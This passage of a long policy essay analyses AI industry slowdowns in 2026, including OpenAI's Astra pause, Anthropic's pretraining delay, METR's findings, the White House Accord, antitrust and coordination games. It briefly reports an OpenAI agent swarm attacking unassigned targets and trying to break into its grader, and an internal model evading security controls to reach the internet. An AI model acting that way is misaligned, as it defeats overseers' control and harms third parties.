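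These conditions make the clause better than simple permission to copy the worst rival. But if every company adopted it, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards in turn, each staying only slightly above the last. The clause does let a company be honest about what it would do under pressure. A company that promises to keep its safeguards but would drop them misleads everyone, and rivals who suspect this will not rely on the promise.

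### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on Astra, a model in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out hacking abilities at its framework's Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and told Axios that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

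OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to look for bad behaviour. OpenAI also required closer monitoring of its models, and this monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

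OpenAI did this while under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic, whose revenue for the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion. The episode is evidence that a company can slow down despite such pressure, although OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to do so after one of its models attacked another company.

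OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen behind because of the slowdown. Altman said in August that the next models would still come soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet.

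### What a costly pause tells others

A company that gives up money or time shows that it takes the danger seriously, and this may matter more than the months gained. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a certain developer would honour a joint pause. If a sincere developer would always make a speech about the dangers of AI, and an insincere one would do so four times in five, hearing the speech should raise the rival's estimate only to about 45 per cent. If a sincere developer would accept a costly delay four times in five, but an insincere one only once in five, seeing the delay should raise the estimate from 40 to 73 per cent.

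In the earlier assurance game, where the threshold was one half, the delay persuades the rival to stop racing but the speech does not. Neither would persuade a rival in a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments may also notice when a company holds back alone. If a company asks for regulation, legislators can reasonably suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. They have less reason to suspect this if the company has already accepted a similar burden on its own.

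The signal works only if outsiders can tell that the pause is real. In August some commenters quoted by Liu wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since nobody outside could tell the difference. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's delay in November, suggesting that the company might just have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would throw away trust for a very small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Those reasons make outright fraud unlikely, but they are less reassuring about a sincere pause that happens to fall at a convenient time.

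### Whether a pause can be spent only once

Someone who accepts all this may still want to save the pause for later. A company three months ahead can use its lead now or closer to the deadline. If it pauses now and no one else does, its rivals will catch up, and a second pause will achieve nothing unless it slows them down. The company will also have less to offer in negotiations, because rivals have little reason to make concessions to a competitor they have caught. If it waits, it can learn more about the danger, and governments may be more willing to act.

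If a company waits for the right moment to hold back, its managers may not recognise that moment when it comes. The potential rewards will also be closest then, and investors most impatient. A company that has never practised stopping may be unable to do it, and its rivals may not believe that it will.

Companies can repeat small pauses, as OpenAI did in August and September. A company can use up its lead only once, but a small pause uses very little of it. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's late start in November set back its progress towards dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the company could easily pause again. But such a small pause also gives rivals little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its business.

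### Pausing from second place

There is a good argument that the developer in second place should pause, although most discussions assume that the leader should. Suppose everybody knows that the leader is two months ahead of the second developer and six months ahead of the third. A leader can spend about as long on precautions as its lead lasts, so a four-month pause by the second developer raises that time from two months to six. A longer pause would give the leader no more time unless the third developer also waited.

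A company in second place also gives up less by pausing, because it was less likely to win anyway. The usual worry about displacement changes as well, since customers and staff who move to the leader lengthen its lead over the third developer, which gives the leader more room for caution.

A pause by the second developer helps only if the leader wants to be careful and believes the pause is real, and if the third developer is well behind. In late 2026 the last condition does not hold among the American companies. If the second paused, the leader would gain a few weeks at most before it had to worry about the third.

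The replacement argument is a bad guide for a company in second place. If its managers think they are more careful than the leader, they will conclude that they must overtake it, and their effort will make the leader less careful. If they are wrong about being more careful, they will have increased the danger without any prospect of putting a more careful company in the lead.

OpenAI's slowdown in August was a partial trial of holding back alone, because the company was second to Anthropic in revenue, though not clearly in capability. Evaluators working inside Anthropic from August to October found rapid progress and no sign that Anthropic was using the extra room the slowdown gave it. But Dearnaley suggests that OpenAI's troubles made it easier for Anthropic to delay in November. He is guessing at Anthropic's motives, though the order of events fits his explanation.

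### METR's findings at Anthropic

Those evaluators came from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. They published their findings on 5 November 2026, less than four weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work, studied data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

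The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate over the previous 19 months. The main result was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, to explain the lower figure.

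Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redacting it was a form of restraint, and a sensible one if the information would help rivals, but it left the public with the conclusion and little of the evidence.

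In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

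### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and that it would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. According to Constantin, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

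The delay was one of several measures. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the second group came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which postponed some launches.

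Of these steps, moving the staff may well set Anthropic back the most. A company can start a training run in January as easily as in November, but it can't replace 100 experienced researchers in six weeks. If the researchers who moved stay in safety work, Anthropic's capability research will probably stay slower long after the delay ends.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum ever in an initial public offering. The company already had this money when it announced the delay, which made the announcement less financially risky. But it now has public shareholders who can sell if they dislike its caution.

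Amodei also announced an experimental rule about recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at improving later models. How much time this costs depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it would make research *k* times as fast as the old model does, a fortnight without it costs

*14 × (1 − 1/k) days*

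| Research with the new model | Time lost for each new model |
|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days |
| 50% faster | 4.7 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days |

At present the rule probably delays each model by a few days at most. It would matter far more if AI systems could build their own successors within days. A company that kept to the rule could then go through at most 26 generations in a year, however quickly its models worked. Lotz reports that Amodei presents the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit, and these figures support that description. It would work as a limit only if Anthropic continued to apply it when each fortnight's wait delayed progress by nearly a fortnight.

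### How rivals responded

OpenAI replied the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI agreed in principle but added no new delay. Its delays in August and September came before Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused them.

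Google DeepMind had given a less encouraging sign a day earlier. Constantin reports that it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, the same kind of work that Anthropic was about to restrict. Amodei had not yet published his essay, so Google DeepMind could not have been responding to it, but its statement shows what a rival was doing when Anthropic decided to wait.

A few days is too short to judge the response. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a rival reconsidering its plans would probably not say so in the first week.

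### What would show that the delay moved the date

Public test scores will not settle the question, because a full six-week setback would lower the score of Anthropic's next model on Epoch AI's index by about three points, no more than the spread among the leading models in October. Better tests may not be ready in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

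Records from inside Anthropic would be more informative because they could show how the company used the chips reserved for the postponed run between November and January. If it used them for alignment and security work, it probably gave up real progress. If it used them for experiments on how to train a better model, it gave up very little. Evaluators could also record, before the run starts, when they would have expected the company to reach a certain level without the delay, and compare that date with the actual one. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, who could report the share of computing power given to each kind of work without revealing how the work is done.

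Even a proven delay at Anthropic would not show that the first dangerous system would arrive later, because OpenAI or Google might build it first. The best evidence of a wider delay would be a rival postponing a training run it had already scheduled, citing Anthropic's example as a reason, and letting an outsider confirm the postponement. A rival's delay without that explanation would be harder to interpret, because security incidents and political pressure affect all the companies and could have caused it. A rival bringing its training runs forward, or hiring the capability researchers whom Anthropic had moved to other work, would be evidence against a wider delay.

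The security work could matter more than the six weeks. Suppose it lowered by ten percentage points the chance that a theft of model weights would wipe out the seven-month American lead over China. It would then preserve an expected 0.7 months of that lead, or about three weeks. The ten points are invented, but three weeks is several times the two or three days that Lifland estimates for the late start. The American companies could use the preserved time later if they all agreed to wait, though the security work would not move the date directly.

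## Getting competing companies to slow down together

If rivals carried on as before, a twelve-month pause by one American company would gain at most three months, while the same pause by the whole American industry would gain about seven. But in a joint pause, each company has to rely on competitors that might profit from breaking the agreement.

### What an agreement has to contain

A joint slowdown needs a shared trigger, so that every company knows when it begins. It also needs a rule on what stops, since "slowing down" could mean anything from postponing a launch to switching off a data centre. It needs outside checks, because a company that suspects its rivals of carrying on in secret will be tempted to do the same, and a penalty that makes leaving unattractive. The agreement also has to cover every company that could otherwise set the date. In the example of A, B and C, a delay until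 month 35 required two companies, and a delay until month 40 required all three.

Checks and penalties work only together. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gained 1 by racing, whatever its rival did. A fine of 2 removes that gain only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations, while a fine of 10 removes it if they catch more than one in ten.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make competing developers more likely to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. The earlier assurance game gives a rough sense of how much each factor matters. In that game, a company got 3 if both companies held back, 2 if it raced alone, 1 if both raced and 0 if it held back alone, so it did better by holding back if the chance that its rival would also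 hold back was above one half.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the game | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to hold back | None, but the expected chance rises | 1/2 |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes ½ | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 2 becomes 1 | 1/3 |
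| Shared downside | A race is worse for everyone | 1 becomes ½ | 1/3 |

With these invented numbers, giving a company that holds back alone half a point of protection does as much as adding a whole point to the reward for joint restraint. The company weighs what it gains by holding back when its rival holds back against what it saves by racing when its rival races. Doubling the gain has the same effect as halving the saving. A penalty for cheating increases the gain, and terms that limit a signatory's losses reduce the saving.

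### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

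The letter was clear about when the pause should start and fairly clear about what should stop. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but proposed no inspectors or penalties. A company that complied would have risked falling six months behind, with no assurance that its competitors were complying too.

Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then" for a different reason. The models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but companies could also have used a pause in 2023 to start building the tools to slow AI down, which the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" complained the world still lacked more than three years later.

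### Coordinated Pausing

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that starts a pause only when tests reveal a danger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and publishes no related research.
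3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same activities on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be more demanding than the threshold that started the pause.

The loosest version relies on public pressure alone. A contract would add penalties, though a rich company might choose to pay and carry on. Alaga and Schuett prefer a "mutual auditor", a single organisation that tests every participant's models, tells the other participants when a model fails, and decides when work may resume. But they doubt that companies with billions of dollars at stake would readily give one auditor so much power. Legislation could require the same tests and pauses, with a regulator in charge.

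They leave open how dangerous a capability must be to warrant a pause, and that question is unlikely to have an easy answer. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people can agree on that and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

They also leave open what counts as a "similar" model, which determines whether the leader keeps its lead. Suppose the danger threshold lies four months of work short of the dangerous system. A reaches it at month 20, B at month 23 and C at month 32. If each developer stops on reaching the threshold and all resume at month 36, all three finish at month 40. Alignment work gets the 40 months it needs, but A loses its whole lead, and Armstrong's race model predicts the least caution when developers are tied. If everyone instead stops when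 A reaches the threshold and resumes at month 36, they finish at months 40, 43 and 52. A keeps its lead and has room to be careful, but C has to stop for sixteen months even though it has built nothing dangerous.

If "similar" is read narrowly, a developer that is well behind has no similar model to stop, so it can keep working while the leaders pause, which produces the dead heat. Alaga and Schuett noted that a developer that is behind might therefore want to trigger a pause to catch up.

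The events of August 2026 partly tested the voluntary version. OpenAI's publicly announced slowdown over Astra roughly matches the first two steps, but the third did not follow. Anthropic kept improving its models quickly, and Amodei said no incident had prompted its own delay in November. OpenAI feared it had crossed a threshold of its own, which no other company had promised to treat as a reason to stop. Alaga and Schuett had recommended the voluntary version only as a stopgap.

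### Slowing down in stages

A phased slowdown gradually lengthens the interval between model generations. Suppose companies normally release a new generation every three months, and they agree to extend the next three intervals to four, five and six months. Those three generations would take 15 months instead of nine, which gains the six months that the 2023 letter asked for.

Pausing in stages is less risky for a company than a single six-month pause, which requires full trust from the start. If a rival ignores the first stage, an honest company has given up one month by the time it finds out, and it can then abandon the arrangement. If the rival keeps its word, the honest company has some reason to trust it with the next stage.

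Release dates are also public, so anyone can check them, but they don't show whether development has slowed. A company that delays its releases can keep using its unreleased models to build better ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and can pack more progress into each generation. To move the capability deadline, the interval has to apply to work inside the company.

Amodei's proposed waiting period comes closer to this. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the longer wait would delay each generation by 30 to 45 days, compared with seven under Anthropic's rule. If AI ever builds its own successors within days, the longer wait would limit a company to four to six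 generations a year instead of 26. A legislature could start at 14 days and lengthen the wait in stages, though only inspectors inside the companies could tell whether the companies were complying.

### Promises that wait for other signatures

A company can cut its exposure further by promising to slow down only once enough others have made the same promise. Crowdfunding websites work similarly, in that nobody pays until the pledges reach a target.

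A company can safely sign such a promise even in a prisoner's dilemma. If too few companies sign, nothing changes. If enough sign, each signer's payoff rises from 1 for racing to 3 for joint restraint. But a company could then get 4 by cheating, so the promise needs inspectors and penalties as much as an ordinary contract does.

The target has to specify which companies must sign, not just how many. In the example, a promise that took effect when any two of the three developers signed might bind only A and C. B, which could build the system at month 27 and would voluntarily wait six months, would still go ahead at month 33. Requiring all three signatures solves that problem but gives each developer a veto, and the last one to sign can demand concessions.

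Anthropic's conditional promise of June 2026 is the closest thing so far to an agreement between competing companies to slow down. But it doesn't specify the other developers or a trigger, so no rival could accept it as it stands.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In their July 2026 statement, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them, but they made no promise. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories: "they don't want a pause".

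Mowshowitz thinks this modesty was the statement's great merit, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign. He also reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilisation. Both may be right, since a blunter statement would have better reflected what many signatories fear, but fewer of them would have signed it.

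By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the statement, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These small shares understate the statement's importance, because OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, as did Amodei and several of his co-founders, and both companies endorsed the text. These people would have to carry out a slowdown, and each company now knows that senior people at the other want the option. In the terms of Askell and her co-authors, the statement probably raised trust a little and changed nothing else.

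### Amodei's three steps

Between July and September, the risk the companies shared became easier to see. In the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

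On 12 September he published a plan to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. First, each frontier company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

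The evaluators matter most for any agreement on pace because they could see what outsiders cannot, such as how much computing power goes to capability research and whether researchers are using a new model before its waiting period ends. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, since they sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but they have legal authority. METR entered Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An evaluator checking a joint slowdown would need permission to tell the other parties about a violation, even if it could not tell them how the models work.

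Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. The heads of the three leading companies, and of xAI, therefore all favoured some version of the plan in public. If mistrust was the only obstacle, this should have brought a joint slowdown close. But Amodei had committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators, and agreeing with his essay did not commit anyone to a date.

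### What the White House Accord binds

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

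The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator would check it independently. An independent board committee would receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

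| What a joint slowdown needs | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| A shared trigger | Monitoring of capabilities, but no level at which anyone must act |
| A rule on what stops | None, though companies must fix the problems they find |
| Outside checks | An external assessment of each company's own controls |
| A penalty for leaving | None |
| Cover over every company able to set the date | Six American companies |

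The Accord does not limit how fast companies do research. A company could double its speed and still comply, as long as it kept monitoring its models and satisfied its auditor. Its board might decide the company had to slow down to fix a problem, but the Accord would not require any rival to wait.

The Accord is also not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The text quoted in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint commitment. The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and reports that Amodei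 called the document only "a start".

The external assessments are the most useful part of the Accord. Amodei wrote in November that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That is generous, since an auditor who visited once a year would seem to satisfy the Accord. Still, a company that already lets auditors in would find it easier to accept inspectors for a slowdown. The Accord's coverage is also fairly good within the United States. Of the seven American companies that Gul names as having leading or substantial models, only Amazon is missing.

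### One law for every developer

A statute would bind the companies all at once, without waiting for each to sign. It could also fix the trigger and punish violations. Amodei now argues for one, on the ground that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what his November essay would require:

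- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block public releases, and also training and use inside the company.
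- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh describes the last principle as a set of capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. This is close to Coordinated Pausing with a regulator in charge, except that each company would have to meet the standard itself and would not have to stop because a rival had failed to meet it.

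Only the last two principles and the power to block training would directly move the deadline. Risk assessments and evaluators give a regulator the information it needs to use those powers. A law containing only the first and third principles could look like a great victory for AI safety without moving the deadline.

The American government has already shown that it can act within weeks to hold models back. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials acted with few published rules, and restricting who could use the models does little to slow the work inside a company.

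Congress has not passed a law on the pace of AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature | Bearing on pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only through the power to block models |
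| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Delays releases more than research |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, they would start around the end of 2028. In September, Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development altogether.

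The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of doing nothing and may cooperate. The draft SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, which is slight evidence for her view.

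### Antitrust law

Until there is a statute, companies that want to slow down together must agree to do so, and American courts are suspicious of agreements among competitors. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement to limit output without considering the companies' reasons for it, and an agreement to delay better products looks similar.

Safety may not be enough to justify a joint slowdown under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that a restraint can't be justified by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The case for a joint AI slowdown relies on nearly the same argument, that competition makes AI dangerous.

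On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the suit as SpaceXAI. They sued on behalf of paying customers across the country. Huamani reports their argument that subscriptions lose value when companies agree to go slower than competition would dictate. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Huamani adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to "Pacing the Frontier".

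The suit looks weak on the facts. Three executives applauded a fourth one's essay, which is not obviously an agreement, and the subscribers would have to show that they received worse models as a result. But even a weak suit can frighten lawyers, and by October it would have been foolish for an executive to propose a timetable to a rival in writing, even if they might have done so in September.

The subscribers object to private agreements between companies to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, but this gains little time. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, but legislation takes a long time to arrive.

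Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks among the companies "or at least enable" them, through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Others think the companies need less than one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

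The usefulness of antitrust guidance depends on what the companies want to do. They can probably share test methods and incident reports under existing law, since neither reduces what they sell. Agreeing on a timetable for slowing down is much riskier, and guidance would not fully protect them, because an agency can say what it won't prosecute but can't stop private customers from suing. Protection from those suits generally requires a statute, and Congress has passed one before. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate under government supervision, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used that provision in 2020, when medical suppliers coordinated deliveries during the pandemic.

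Alaga and Schuett suggest another way to avoid antitrust problems, in which each company signs a separate agreement with an auditor or industry body rather than with its rivals. They admit they are not antitrust experts, and they may be too hopeful, because courts can find a conspiracy among competitors that all deal through the same intermediary. A federal appeals court did so in 2015, in a case where publishers had coordinated e-book prices through Apple. An auditor that set its thresholds independently would be legally safer than one that carried out a plan the companies had already made.

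### The charge that leaders want to lock in their position

Many officials and critics suspect that the companies are asking for a cartel. The Trump administration has criticized their request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to make private agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

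These critics can cite Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown could be very profitable for the leading companies, since they would spend less on chips and training while still selling the best models.

The two requests that Ferguson contrasts are compatible, because a company that expects legislation to take years might want to talk to its rivals in the meantime. But motives are hard to establish, and whether the companies act out of greed or sincere fear, their agreement could either delay the dangerous system or fail to.

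It is more useful to look at which companies a proposed rule would stop. In the earlier example, a freeze on all three developers preserved A's lead, while a threshold that stopped each developer when it got there let B and C catch up. So a leader that asks for a freeze on everyone deserves more suspicion than one that accepts a threshold that would bind it first. Amodei's proposed law looks fairly good by this test, because Parekh reports that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Smaller companies could continue until they reached it.

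But the better the rule answers the objection that it locks in the leaders' advantage, the closer together it leaves the companies when work resumes. They will then be tempted to cut their precautions, so a threshold needs strict conditions for restarting. A freeze has less need of such conditions, but it would be very hard to defend in court or in Congress. Putting a regulator in charge of the restart would help with both lock-in and the temptation to cut precautions, since the leaders could neither prolong the slowdown to protect their profits nor end it early to get ahead.

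### Companies outside the agreement

If companies outside an agreement carry on at the same speed, a joint pause gains no more time than the signatories' lead over the most advanced of them. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might therefore stop working as soon as xAI or Meta caught up. Staff and customers could also move to a company that refused to sign, which would give it a reason to refuse and help it catch up sooner.

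Nvidia could help more than one would expect from its own models. It supplies chips to nearly everyone, so it could make it harder for an outsider to overtake companies that had slowed down. The Accord contains no such request, and Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September plan while other executives supported it. Nvidia profits from fast growth, so it is unlikely to enforce a slowdown unless the law requires it to.

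Legislation could cover every American company, including Amazon and any new firm that former employees start. It would not bind Chinese developers, so their average lag of seven months would limit how long American companies could pause. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, a ban on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Those measures might lengthen the lag, but a pause lasting years would still require Chinese developers to slow down.

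## Getting rival states to slow down together

Chinese developers would slow down if their government ordered it, but that government has little reason to do so while American companies carry on. The US government faces the same problem with China. A treaty could bind both countries and every company in them, but no court or police force could make either government comply. Each would therefore keep the treaty only while it had its own reasons to.

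### What a treaty has to achieve

A treaty moves the capability deadline only if it covers every state where somebody could build the dangerous system while the treaty lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, consider narrower arrangements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up.

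Governments must also discover cheating before the cheat finishes the system. If inspectors and spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, a project that needs twelve months has a 28 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that needs three months has a 73 per cent chance. Governments can improve the odds of detection by searching harder, or by making everyone stop at an earlier stage of development so that a cheat has more work left to do.

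An agreement to slow down can work only if members would lose more by leaving than by staying, and if countries outside it can't take over the work that members give up. Otherwise, each country that joins increases what the next one gains by staying out.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

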